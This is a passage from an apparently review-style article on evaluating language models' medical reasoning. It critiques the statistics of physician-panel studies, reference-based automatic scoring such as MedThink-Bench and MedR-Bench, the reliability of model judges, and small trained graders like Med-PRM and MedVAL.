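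The comparison shows no detectable difference in soundness, the most important dimension. Med-CoReasoner won 18 of the 29 untied pairs, or 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 79%. That range includes both no preference and a strong one, so the study does not establish either that the systems differ in soundness or that they are equally sound. On safety, Gao and colleagues emphasise that their system won or tied in 90% of pairs, but half of the pairs were ties, so GPT-5.1 also won or tied in 60%.

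The clearest result is for localization, but the questionnaire asked which reasoning "sounds more natural in the local clinical context", which is closer to a test of plausibility than of soundness.

Even these p-values are too low, because the sign test treats the 40 judgements as independent when they came from only four physicians. A physician who likes detailed explanations will tend to prefer the more detailed response in all ten pairs, so the tenth judgement adds less information than the first. If the correlation between one physician's judgements were 0.2, the 40 judgements would carry about as much information as 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 14, independent ones. Gao and colleagues do not break the results down by physician, so the actual correlation is unknown.

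A stricter test of a claim about physicians in general would give each physician one vote. Even if all four voted for Med-CoReasoner, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. Even a unanimous panel would need at least six physicians to get below 0.05.

The study also compared the systems on four dimensions, which made it more likely that at least one difference would appear significant by chance. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by four, which raises localization to 0.024 and safety to 0.047. Even a slight further adjustment for clustering would push the safety result above the 0.05 threshold.

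The physicians may also have been able to tell the systems apart. GPT-5.1 is response A in both of the Spanish pairs that the paper prints, and Gao and colleagues do not say whether they varied the order. One of these pairs is about which nerve to numb before a biopsy near a lower front tooth. Both responses name the same nerve, but Med-CoReasoner's is more than twice as long and mentions "the context provided" (in Spanish), which refers to the reference passages the system had looked up.

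### A marked-up case of frostbite

In a second task, each physician read one more question with both systems' answers and highlighted correct passages in green and incorrect, unsupported or misleading ones in red. The red highlights identify what a physician objected to, which a count of wins does not.

In the published example, which is Korean, all the toes on a man's right foot have turned black three weeks after severe frostbite. He now has a fever, growing confusion and a skin infection that has spread to the middle of his foot. GPT-5.1's answer was antibiotics first, then surgery if his condition required it. Med-CoReasoner's answer was that surgeons had to remove the dead tissue, by amputation if necessary, because the tissue was feeding the infection. According to a comment published with the case, Med-CoReasoner's reasoning is more appropriate and more accurate because antibiotics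 cannot penetrate dead tissue and delay increases mortality.

This is more useful to a developer than a tally because it traces the disagreement to one clinical judgement, whether surgery can wait. But the 40 pairs were meant to isolate better reasoning behind the same answer, and this case can't show that because the two systems recommend different treatments. A physician who thinks the patient needs surgery now will mark an argument for antibiotics as wrong because they disagree with its conclusion. Only one physician marked the case, and a second might have coloured different sentences.

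### Other panel designs

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open-weight model on questions generated from clinical guidelines. Two practising physicians compared its reasoning with GPT-5.0's on 30 diagnostic cases that both models had got right. Each physician judged 20 cases, ten of which they shared, giving 40 judgements per dimension. The team hid the models' names, randomised the order of the responses and showed the physicians the true diagnosis. It also published the raw counts.

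| Dimension | MedGuideX better | Same | GPT-5.0 better | Published win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding in the case | 17 | 20 | 3 | 85% |
| Validity | 23 | 11 | 6 | 79% |
| Completeness | 36 | 1 | 3 | 92% |
| Clarity | 17 | 7 | 16 | 52% |

The published win rates leave out ties. The 85% for grounding comes from the 20 judgements that were not ties, and MedGuideX gave the better response in 17 of all 40, or 43%. Shen and colleagues call this dimension "evidence faithfulness", but it measures whether the reasoning sticks to the findings in the case. That is part of soundness and does not show how the model reached its answer.

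The three results other than clarity are statistically stronger than any in the Med-CoReasoner study, with sign-test p-values below 0.003. They still reflect the preferences of only two physicians. Shen and colleagues had both physicians judge ten of the cases to measure agreement, but they do not report the level of agreement.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) collected far more judgements in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*. They used DeepSeek-R1 to generate reasoning about 200 fertility patients with three kinds of prompt: one with no worked examples, one with five randomly chosen examples with brief reasoning, and one with six examples with detailed reasoning, selected by physicians to cover the main treatments. Two specialists scored all 600 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them.

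The selected examples gave the best results for logical clarity, use of key information and clinical accuracy. Accuracy averaged 4.18 with the selected examples, 3.91 with random examples and 3.85 with no examples. Every patient appeared under all three prompts, so differences between patients cancelled out and the study could detect a gap of about 0.3 points (p < 0.001). It could not determine whether the number, depth or variety of the examples was responsible for the gap. Both specialists work at the hospital that supplied the records, so they may have favoured reasoning written in that hospital's style.

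The two specialists' scores were within one point of each other 88% to 100% of the time, depending on the prompt and the dimension. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most scores were 4 or 5, and two raters choosing between 4 and 5 at random would always be within one point. Liu and colleagues also calculated a weighted kappa, which they treat as secondary because kappa tends to be low when scores barely vary. That is a fair reason, but a low kappa would also mean that the specialists seldom rated the same texts as better.

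The study does show that specialist readers can find differences that an automatic grader misses. In one case, a couple needed genetic testing of their embryos, which requires injecting a single sperm into each egg so that stray DNA does not contaminate the test. The reasoning from the two weaker prompts recommended ordinary fertilisation because the man's semen was normal. GPT-4o graded the same 600 texts with the same rubric, but its average scores for the three prompts were all between 3.96 and 4.00.

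In *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, predicted whether each of 390 patients would be in remission after 12 weeks on an antidepressant, and gave a five-sentence rationale. One psychiatrist and two psychiatry residents each scored the rationales on five-point scales, but only for the 256 correct predictions.

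Ratings for consistency, meaning how well the rationale fits the prediction, averaged 4.2 overall, but the three raters' own averages were 3.4, 4.3 and 4.9. The psychiatrist gave the lowest average for consistency and the highest for helpfulness (4.5), while the resident who gave 4.9 for consistency gave the lowest for helpfulness (3.9). If some raters were simply stricter than others, they would have scored lower on both scales, so the raters probably understood the scales differently.

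The raters' average scores for medical correctness were almost the same, from 4.2 to 4.4. But raters can have similar averages while marking down entirely different texts, and Park and colleagues report no agreement statistic. Their table also contains at least one error, a standard deviation of 2.6 for human likeness, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Reviewing only correct answers

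Gao, Shen and Park and their colleagues restricted their reviews to correct answers. In *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), two primary care physicians also reviewed only correctly classified cases, 70 in total, from a system that detects cognitive impairment from speech. Liu and colleagues went further and gave the model the clinicians' diagnosis and treatment plan, so it only had to write reasoning that led to them.

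A physician who sees that a response has the wrong diagnosis will probably mark down its reasoning as well, so a comparison of reasoning becomes a comparison of accuracy. When both diagnoses are right, any preference has to come from something else in the text.

But the restriction removes the cases in which persuasive reasoning can do the most harm. Park and colleagues left out 134 wrong predictions and acknowledge that this "likely inflates perceived quality scores". A doctor using the model could not leave them out, because nobody knows at the time which predictions are wrong. The model's predictions of remission were right only 52% of the time, so almost half of the rationales a doctor read for them would support a false forecast. Correctness is also a poor filter for forecasts in general, because a carefully reasoned forecast can fail for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

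Reviewing only cases that both models got right can also mislead readers about which model is better. On the benchmark that supplied the cases for the MedGuideX study, GPT-5.0 found the right diagnosis 55% of the time and MedGuideX 41%. The physicians' cases therefore came from at most 41% of the benchmark, and the physicians preferred the reasoning of MedGuideX, the model that was wrong more often. Questions that both models get right are also likely to be easier than average, with fewer places for the reasoning to go wrong. This may be one reason half of the safety judgements in the Med-CoReasoner study were ties.

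Shen and colleagues used a model to judge which answers were correct. In their published sample questionnaire page, the true diagnosis is hyperlipemic abdominal crisis, in which extremely high blood fats cause severe pain without pancreatitis, but one of the two responses gives pancreatitis as the diagnosis. Either the page is only a mock-up or the judge accepted a wrong answer.

### Length and fluency

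*CLExEval* (Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues, 2026) included wrong answers. The researchers prepared five versions of each of 40 rare cases, removing more of the important clues each time. They had GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, both weak models by current standards, diagnose every version. A panel of two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the reasoning from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Two raters read each text, which produced 5,600 scores with an ICC of 0.80.

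As clues were removed, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95% to 32.5%, but the quality of its writing hardly declined. In the versions with the fewest clues, it averaged 0.88 for communication but only 0.45 for diagnostic precision. Its score for depth of justification never fell below 0.5, even when the diagnosis was wrong. Part of this fluency came from the prompt, which included a worked example and an instruction to explain its thinking like a senior diagnostician teaching a junior. HuatuoGPT received neither the example nor the instruction.

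Ajmal M. and colleagues call the gap between the scores for communication and precision an "evaluation illusion", but the gap does not prove that good writing swayed the panel. The raters gave low marks for the diagnosis and high marks for the writing, as a rubric with separate dimensions requires. Half marks for justifying a wrong diagnosis may be too generous, or they may be fair when the researchers had removed the clue to the right one. The "verbosity bias" in the abstract refers to the model's loss of accuracy, so it is not evidence of a preference for long texts. The illusion is much clearer in model judges. Four of them received the correct diagnosis along with 142 texts that the panel had failed, and they approved between 48% and 100% of those texts.

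Length is difficult to separate from quality because a longer response can be more complete. This complicates the MedGuideX result, in which physicians strongly preferred the model for completeness but were evenly split on clarity. In one published case, which was not part of the physician comparison, a woman had fluid under the retina. MedGuideX's response is about four times as long as GPT-5.0's and reaches the right diagnosis, but it places a few inflammatory cells in the front chamber of the eye, where there was no inflammation according to the case report. The cells were in the vitreous, the gel behind the lens. A physician comparing responses for completeness could easily reward the longer one and overlook the mistake.

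Researchers could test whether length itself sways physicians by showing them the same reasoning in a short and a long version, or by reporting win rates separately for pairs of similar length. None of these studies did either.

### What a stronger panel needs

More raters per text would make each score more reliable. If a single rater's scores have an ICC of r, the average of k raters has an ICC of

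k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between individual raters (r) is 0.5, the reliability of their average score is 0.67 with two raters, 0.80 with four and 0.89 with eight. In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description* (2026), eight speech-language pathologists rated the same ten explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight raters are enough to identify the explanations that divide opinion, but ten explanations are too few to estimate how often the model makes mistakes. Studies have to choose between more raters and more texts because reviewing takes so much time. Ajmal M. and colleagues estimate that producing and scoring their dataset took 1,000 hours for 40 cases and two models.

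Researchers could estimate how many errors a panel misses by inserting a known mistake into otherwise sound reasoning, such as the claim that a normal ST segment rules out a heart attack, and counting how many physicians notice. Suppose a panel finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. If it also marks 30 genuine errors in the unaltered texts, the true number is probably closer to 50, provided that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Researchers could also test the effect of style by planting the same error in a plain and a polished version of a text.

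Researchers should report chance-corrected agreement for each dimension, along with the distribution of scores, so that readers can tell real consensus from a tendency to give everything a 4 or a 5. Results for each rater would also help. Readers can see the disagreement about consistency in Park and colleagues' study only because the paper included these results.

Finally, the team should state the sample size in advance and explain what differences a sample of that size can detect. In the Med-CoReasoner study, when physicians had a preference on soundness, they favoured one system 62% of the time. If that is the true rate, an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual threshold of 0.05 takes about 130 untied judgements. With ties as common as they were in that study, the team would need about 180 pairs instead of 40, and more if only a few physicians supply the judgements. Detecting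 rare but dangerous errors takes even larger samples. If a panel reads 40 texts and finds no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 7%, even if the physicians would have noticed every one.

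## Scoring reasoning automatically against a clinician's reference

Physicians take so long to score reasoning that most panels read only a few dozen texts. To save time, clinicians can write out the reasoning for each case once, and a judge model can then compare any number of texts with this reference reasoning.

### Recall and precision of reasoning steps

Scoring starts by splitting the reference reasoning into steps that each make one point. For each reference step, the judge decides whether the model's text covers it. Some systems also split the model's text into steps and check whether each one is true. Two proportions summarise the results:

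recall = reference steps that the text covers / all reference steps

precision = stated steps that are correct / all stated steps

Omissions lower recall, and false statements lower precision. The step error rate is the share of judged steps that contain a factual error. If the judge marks no step as uncertain, precision is 1 minus this rate. Precision doesn't require a reference, and one audit of distilled models, covered in a later section, judges steps in isolation.

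Suppose a physician writes five reference steps for the invented case of the woman who becomes breathless after a knee replacement:

1. Recent surgery raises the risk of a clot.
2. Sudden breathlessness, pain on breathing in and low oxygen fit a clot in the lungs.
3. The clear X-ray makes pneumonia and pneumothorax less likely.
4. An ECG without ST elevation does not exclude a heart attack, so she needs a troponin test.
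5. A CT scan of the lung arteries should confirm the diagnosis.

| Text | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences that state only steps 1 and 2 | 2/5 = 40% | 2/2 = 100% |
| A long answer that states all five steps and five false claims | 5/5 = 100% | 5/10 = 50% |
| The original answer, with its false rule about the ECG | 3/5 = 60% | 2/3 = 67% |

Deleting the false sentence from the original answer would raise its precision to 100% but leave its recall at 60%. A score based on recall alone therefore does not penalize the dangerous rule about the ECG. Precision also depends on how the judge splits the text into steps. The answer's first sentence covers both the surgery and the symptoms, and counting it as two steps raises precision from 67% to 75%.

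### MedThink-Bench

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison of automatic scores with experts' scores. They took questions from ten public medical datasets, removed duplicates and questions with images, and had medical experts select 500 that required several steps of reasoning. The questions cover ten areas, including diagnosis, treatment, pharmacology and ethics. Two physicians independently wrote step-by-step reasoning for each question, and a third settled their disagreements.

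Twelve models answered the questions and explained their reasoning. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the model's whole explanation and one expert step at a time, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether the explanation supported that step. The score is the share of expert steps that received a yes, so it measures recall. Checking each expert step against the whole explanation avoids having to pair up individual steps, which helps when the model and the expert divide the argument differently.

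Zhou and colleagues compared this method with two alternatives. In the first, the same judge received the question and the correct answer but no reference reasoning, and estimated how many steps the question needed and how many of them the explanation contained. The second used five text-similarity metrics. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how many words and phrases a text shares with the reference. BERTScore, another of the five, compares numerical representations of the words, so it can detect related meanings.

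| Method | Average scores of the 12 models | Correlation with experts' scores | Agreement with experts' ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.45 to 0.76 | | |
| Judge with reference | 0.48 to 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Judge without reference | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Text-similarity metrics | 0.55 to 0.63 (BERTScore) | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the number of pairs of models that both put in the same order, subtracting the number they put in opposite orders, and dividing by the total number of pairs. Twelve models make 66 pairs. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.88 means that the judge agreed with the experts on 62 pairs and disagreed on 4 when it had a reference. Without one, it agreed on 35 and disagreed on 31, which is only slightly better than chance.

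Word overlap fails because small changes in wording can reverse a medical claim. "A normal ECG rules out a heart attack" and "a normal ECG never rules out a heart attack" share almost every word. It also misses synonyms such as "low oxygen" and "hypoxia", which have no words in common. The judge without a reference failed because it gave every model a high score. An explanation that repeats the facts of the case in a sensible order looks complete when there is no reference to show what is missing.

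When the judge had the reference, its average scores were close to the experts', but it disagreed with them on many individual judgments. When the judge gave credit, the experts agreed about 85% of the time, and the judge gave credit in about 84% of the cases where the experts did. The two kinds of error are about equally common, so they largely cancel out in an average over 500 questions, but not in the score of a single text. In one published error, the judge gave credit for an idea that the model had considered and later rejected.

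The paper also leaves unclear how independent the experts' scores were. One passage says that experts decided for themselves how many steps each question needed, while another says that they checked whether the annotated steps were present. If the experts worked from the same list of steps as the judge, some of the correlation comes from that list, and an error in it would affect both sets of scores in the same way.

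The choice of judge affects scores more than the wording of its prompt. Across five versions of the prompt, the explanations by Llama-3.3-70B averaged between 0.54 and 0.57. Seven larger judges gave them average scores between 0.52 and 0.55, but three small Llama judges, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, gave them between 0.70 and 0.89. These judges were general-purpose models, and researchers have since trained small judges specifically for this task.

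The method's main practical advantage is speed. Experts took an average of 62 hours to score the explanations, while GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents.

The scores for reasoning and for answers often didn't match. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy (69%), but MedGemma-27B, which answered only 38% of questions correctly, had the best reasoning score from both the experts and the judge. Zhou and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can contain partly valid reasoning. Another possible reason is that recall only counts what a model writes down. Because o3 doesn't return its raw reasoning, it could lose credit for steps it took but left out of its reply.

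An example in the preprint of the study by Zhou and colleagues shows that recall gives credit for partly valid reasoning but does not penalize false statements outside the reference steps. A man develops pneumonia a week after entering hospital with a stroke. The reference has three steps: his fever and blood results suggest a bacterial infection, the timing suggests that he caught it in hospital, and *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in such patients. Llama-3.3-70B covered the first two but chose a different bacterium, so it scored 2 out of 3. It lost no points for describing a white cell count of 8,900 as slightly elevated, although this is within the normal range.

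### Case reports as a source of references

Expert-written references are expensive, which is why MedThink-Bench has only 500 questions. Published case reports offer a much larger supply, because doctors often use them to explain why they rejected other diagnoses. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) started with 98,994 reports and used language models to select suitable ones, separate the patient's presentation from the discussion, and list the doctors' reasons. This produced 14,489 cases, 897 of them for testing. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and judged the listed reasons to be clinically relevant and faithful to the report in 93%.

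The benchmark's measure, reasoning recall, is the share of a report's reasons that appear in the model's reasoning, averaged over all cases. Wu and colleagues chose not to measure precision against the report because case reports are not exhaustive, and a reason missing from one may still be valid. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recall of the models whose reasoning was available, at 64.2%. The reasons that models missed were commonly competing diagnoses or findings that excluded one. The researchers could not score o3, the most accurate model in the study, because they had no access to its full reasoning.

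A physician checked 89 of the judge's decisions, each on one pair of a reason and a reasoning trace, and upheld 84 (94%). This is encouraging, but reviewers are more likely to agree with a decision they see before making their own. A stricter test would hide the judge's decisions until the physician had made theirs.

Recall also rose strongly with the length of the reasoning (a correlation of 0.79 across the handful of models tested). Longer reasoning may have higher recall because it is more thorough, or just because a model that mentions many possibilities is bound to mention some of the right ones. Recall cannot distinguish the two because it does not penalize irrelevant or false additions.

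One published example has this weakness. A man who had received a liver transplant for Wilson disease, a disorder of copper metabolism, developed psychosis, and his doctors eventually diagnosed schizophrenia after excluding a recurrence of Wilson disease, a side effect of his transplant drug tacrolimus, and other medical causes or substance use. A small Llama model's reasoning covered one of these three exclusions. After training on reasoning from other case reports, the model covered all three and received a perfect score. But its new reasoning also included the claim that low tacrolimus levels rule out liver rejection in a patient who has stopped taking his medication. This inference is backwards, because a doctor would expect low levels in such a patient.

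MedR-Bench, described by Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, also uses case reports but measures false statements as well. It has 1,453 cases, 957 about diagnosis and 496 about treatment, with reference reasoning that GPT-4o drew from the discussion sections. An automatic evaluator splits a model's reasoning into steps, decides which ones add something new, looks up medical resources online to check them, and compares them with the reference. It produces three scores:

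- efficiency = steps that add something new / all steps
- factuality = correct new steps / all new steps
- completeness = reference steps mentioned / all reference steps

Factuality is a form of precision, and completeness is recall. The online check lets a correct step count as factual even if the case report doesn't mention it.

The five models tested, all from late 2024 or early 2025, generally scored about 90% or more for factuality. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reached 98.75% on recommending examinations. Efficiency on this task ranged from 86.5% for Alibaba's QwQ, which often repeated itself, to 98.6% for DeepSeek-R1. Qiu and colleagues found that the models often missed critical steps, though most of what they stated was accurate.

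Individual texts can contain errors even when the factuality score is high. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a text with ten steps has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of containing at least one error. Qiu and colleagues treat everything in the reference as essential, so a step counts as "critical" if it appears in the case report, even though it may matter little to the patient.

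Completeness also can't show that a model left out a reasoning step if the report left it out too. Doctors rarely write down why they ordered a test, so Qiu and colleagues couldn't calculate completeness for recommended examinations. They could still compare the tests the models recommended with the tests the patients had. When the models had one chance to request tests, even the best named only 44% of those the patients had.

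### Comparing the structure of reasoning

Automatic assessment can also examine the structure of reasoning. *Clinical Reasoning Graphs* (Patel, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, turns reasoning into networks. The nodes are clinical findings, possible diagnoses and similar items, and the links show how they relate, such as whether a finding supports a diagnosis or counts against it. In one example, a model first favours idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, but switches to sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, after nodules and swollen lymph nodes count against fibrosis.

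The idea comes from research on expert doctors, who are thought to reuse mental templates when they meet similar patients. If models do something similar, their graphs should be more alike for similar cases than for unrelated ones. Patel used three kinds of prompt to test five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 50 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians had rated the cases from easy to hard. GPT-5.4 converted the models' 750 texts into graphs. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs and found that 98.4% of their links were correct.

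Similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.475 for cases in the same clinical group and 0.472 for cases in different groups. Patel also compared the graphs of different models on the same case. Similarity averaged 0.488 when both models had the right diagnosis and 0.484 when both were wrong, a difference that chance could easily explain.

So similarity did not track correctness, but the reason may lie more in the measure than in the models. Patel's breakdown shows that about 89% of the similarity score comes from general features of the graphs, such as the mix of link types, which hardly vary. Another 11% comes from pairs of graphs that both lack a type of node called a semantic qualifier, which the formula counts as a perfect match. Shared findings and diagnoses contribute only about 0.3%, although a measure of clinical reasoning should reflect that two models that both solve a case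 have named the same disease. Randomly shuffling the labels on the nodes gives a similarity of 0.466, close to the figures for real pairs.

When Patel isolated the clinical content, similar cases did overlap more than unrelated ones (0.0021 versus 0.0006), but both figures were close to zero. This measure is also unreliable, since extracting a graph twice from the same text gave a content similarity of only 0.43. The clinical groups are broad as well, so two rare lung diseases in the same group may call for very different reasoning. Patel had no graphs from physicians to show how consistent a good doctor's reasoning would be, and reports only that no templates were detectable, which doesn't prove that none exist.

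### Valid reasoning that the reference lacks

A reference usually records one route to the diagnosis, but there may be others. In the invented case, a doctor could use the Wells score, a standard checklist for clots in the lung. The woman gets points for her recent surgery, her fast heart rate and the lack of a more likely diagnosis, enough to justify going straight to a CT scan. An answer that follows this route covers the reference's steps about surgery and the scan but may skip the rest. If it does, its recall is 40%, the same as for the two-sentence answer that never mentions a scan.

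The instructions to the judge can make this worse. Zhou and colleagues think the stronger judges gave consistent scores because they followed instructions such as rejecting explanations that deviate from the reference. Explanations that contradict the reference may well be wrong, but this instruction also rejects those that differ from it and may be just as good. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They say their recall measure shows how closely a model follows the reasoning of the clinicians who wrote the reports, and they do not treat it as an absolute standard.

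Case reports are also limited as references. Authors write them after they know the diagnosis, for readers who want to learn from an unusual patient. A report may discuss a rare alternative at length and leave out the routine reasoning that a doctor would need at the bedside.

Scoring precision alongside recall helps identify these cases. A text with high precision and low recall may have serious gaps, or it may follow a sound line of reasoning that the reference lacks, so it is a good candidate for physician review.

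### What correlation and raw agreement conceal

A judge's scores can correlate highly with experts' scores and still be wrong, because correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignores any constant difference between them. If experts give three texts 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and a judge gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation is a perfect 1. But a hospital that required a score of 0.7 would accept two texts that fail by the experts' scores. GPT-4o-mini's average scores in MedThink-Bench were close to the experts', so it had no large constant error there. The small Llama judges scored the same explanations much higher than the large ones did, so each new judge needs its own check.

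Raw agreement can mislead too, because some of it happens by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 model judges on three general benchmarks, with about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie, raw agreement with people was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than kappa, which corrects for chance. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify correct answers, and 10 points on RewardBench.

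Chance explains only part of the gap on MT-Bench between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about a third because there are three possible verdicts. On that basis, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. But they calculated raw agreement only for pairs where people had a preference, while kappa appears to include ties. Much of the further drop to 0.51 probably comes from ties that the judges did not recognise.

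The size of the gap between percent agreement and kappa therefore doesn't apply to medical scoring, where the judge usually answers yes or no about a single step. There, the gap depends on how common each answer is. In the MedCaseReasoning check, if the judge and the physician each marked about half of the reasons as covered, chance agreement would be 50%, and their 94% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.89. High agreement is much more likely to mislead when the judge scores factuality. If 90% of steps are correct, a judge that approves every step is right 90% of the time, but it has a kappa of 0 and never finds an error.

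The audit also shows that a consistent judge can be biased. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it repeated a comparison (a reliability of 0.99), but it favoured one position so strongly that swapping the two answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. A judge that does well on one benchmark may also do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench.

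None of the judges had more than a tiny preference for longer answers, at least with the single set of instructions that Norman and colleagues used. Longer answers still have an advantage in a recall score, because even an unbiased judge will find more reference steps in a text that says more.

### Checklists, weights and order checks

The simplest way to make the judge's task more specific is to replace ratings with yes-or-no questions. For example, "Does the text say that a normal ECG does not exclude a heart attack?" requires much less judgment than "How complete is the differential, from 1 to 5?" In their review of rubrics, Jiang and colleagues cite CheckEval, a study by Lee and colleagues in which this change raised average agreement between twelve judges by 0.45. They caution that this is raw agreement, so chance may account for part of it.

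Jiang and colleagues also recommend reporting completeness and correctness separately. They cite ExpertLongBench, a set of long writing tasks in medicine and other fields. Models covered more than two thirds of the items on experts' checklists, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. A combined score would not show which of the two was poor.

Plain recall treats every reference step as equally important. Clinicians can instead give each step a weight:

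weighted recall = total weight of the steps covered / total weight of all steps

Suppose the steps about the troponin test and the CT scan in the invented case each have a weight of 5, because omitting them could endanger the patient, and the other three steps each have a weight of 1, for a total of 13. The original answer, which covers only the three lighter steps, falls from 60% to 3/13, or 23%. The answer based on the Wells score rises from 40% to 6/13, or 46%, because it includes the scan. The two-sentence answer falls from 40% to 2/13, or 15%.

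Weighted recall still ignores false statements, so Jiang and colleagues propose dividing checklist items into required, optional and prohibited. OpenAI's HealthBench, which grades health conversations against criteria written by physicians, already gives negative points for harmful content. If the rule that a normal ST segment excludes a heart attack were a prohibited item worth −5, the original answer's total would fall from 3 to −2. Optional items could give credit for a valid alternative, such as the Wells score, if the clinicians thought of it in advance. The clinicians have to set the weights and prohibited items for each case, which uses up some of the time automatic scoring saves.

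Norman and colleagues suggest a minimum set of checks before anyone relies on the judge, including reporting kappa, running each comparison in both orders, repeating the evaluation at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks of different kinds. Running both orders applies when a judge compares two texts. For a checklist, a similar test would be to shuffle the items and see whether the answers change. The MedThink-Bench judge avoids item-order effects because it is given only one reference step at a time.

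## Small models trained to grade medical reasoning

The general-purpose judge in MedThink-Bench was unreliable without expert reference reasoning. Several teams have trained small models to grade medical text without such a reference. A stronger model labels steps or whole texts as right or wrong, often with the correct answer or medical documents to consult, and the small model learns to reproduce those labels. This is a form of distillation, but the small model learns to grade reasoning rather than to write it like the student models in the next section.

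A grader that scores individual steps is called a process reward model because developers can use its scores as rewards when training other models.

### How Med-PRM learned to score steps

Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to grade each step of a solution. They took about 11,700 questions, mostly from MedQA, and sampled 16 step-by-step solutions to each. After filtering the solutions, they had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label every step 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect). They gave Gemini the correct answer and passages retrieved from clinical guidelines, textbooks and other medical collections. The labels cost about $20.

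The grader gets the question, the retrieved passages and the solution, but not the correct answer. After each step it predicts a plus or a minus sign, and the probability p of a plus is the step's score. Training minimises

loss = −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is the teacher's label and the sum runs over all steps. If the teacher labelled a step correct, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. The loss rewards agreement with the teacher, even where the teacher is wrong.

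An older method labels steps without medical judgement. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how often the completions reach the correct answer. This gives low scores to correct steps in hard questions. In one example, a woman with an overactive thyroid has double vision. The first two steps of a solution correctly connect her eye signs to thyroid disease, but the fifth blames overactive nerves instead of the autoimmune disease behind her eyes. The older method scored the first two steps 0 and 0.125 because few completions from them reached the correct answer. Gemini labelled both steps correct and the later ones incorrect, as the medical experts did.

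### Combining the step scores

To compare whole texts, a grader needs one score per text. Suppose it scores three answers to the same question, each with three steps:

| Text | Step scores | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.50 | **0.83** | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.42 | **0.75** |
| C | 0.95, 0.85, 0.65 | 0.82 | **0.52** | 0.65 |

Each rule gives a different text the highest score. The average is highest for A, although A's last step is as likely to be wrong as right. The product, which is the probability that every step is correct if errors are independent, is highest for C, but it also penalises length, since an extra step can only lower it. The minimum, which is the score of a text's weakest step, is highest for B.

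The average is also easy to inflate. Adding seven obvious statements, each scored 0.99, to text A raises its average from 0.83 to 0.94. Its minimum stays at 0.50 and its product falls slightly.

Med-PRM uses the lowest step score as the overall score, while *EviGen* (2026), which trains a grader for clinical rationales, multiplies the step scores. Given a correct step and one with a deliberately inserted error, EviGen's grader scores the correct one higher about 98% of the time (AUROC 0.978). For rationales without inserted errors, the team relied on a model judge because step labels would have required expert annotation.

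### MedVAL: grading whole texts

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL, which assigns one of four risk levels to a whole text, such as a summary of a radiology report. The team trained it with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the teacher and without physician labels. For each of 2,000 inputs, they paired a clean text with one into which GPT-4o had put errors of a chosen severity. GPT-4o then estimated the severity of the errors, and the team kept only the examples where the estimates closely matched the intended levels.

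Twelve physicians rated 840 test texts from six tasks, and many of the texts contained deliberate errors. The released grader, MedVAL-4B, is a trained version of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Training raised its F1, which combines precision and recall, from 43% to 53% on the four risk levels. GPT-4o scored 54.5% without extra training and 58.7% after training on the same kind of data.

The better-known result is for the simpler choice between safe and unsafe, where training raised the average F1 of the five models from 66% to 83%. Most of that gain comes from Llama-3.2-3B, which initially called almost everything safe and rose from 15% to 81%. The other four models' average rose from 79% to 83%. MedVAL-4B caught about as many unsafe texts after training as before (86% before, 84% after), but the share of safe texts it correctly passed rose from 64% to 75%.

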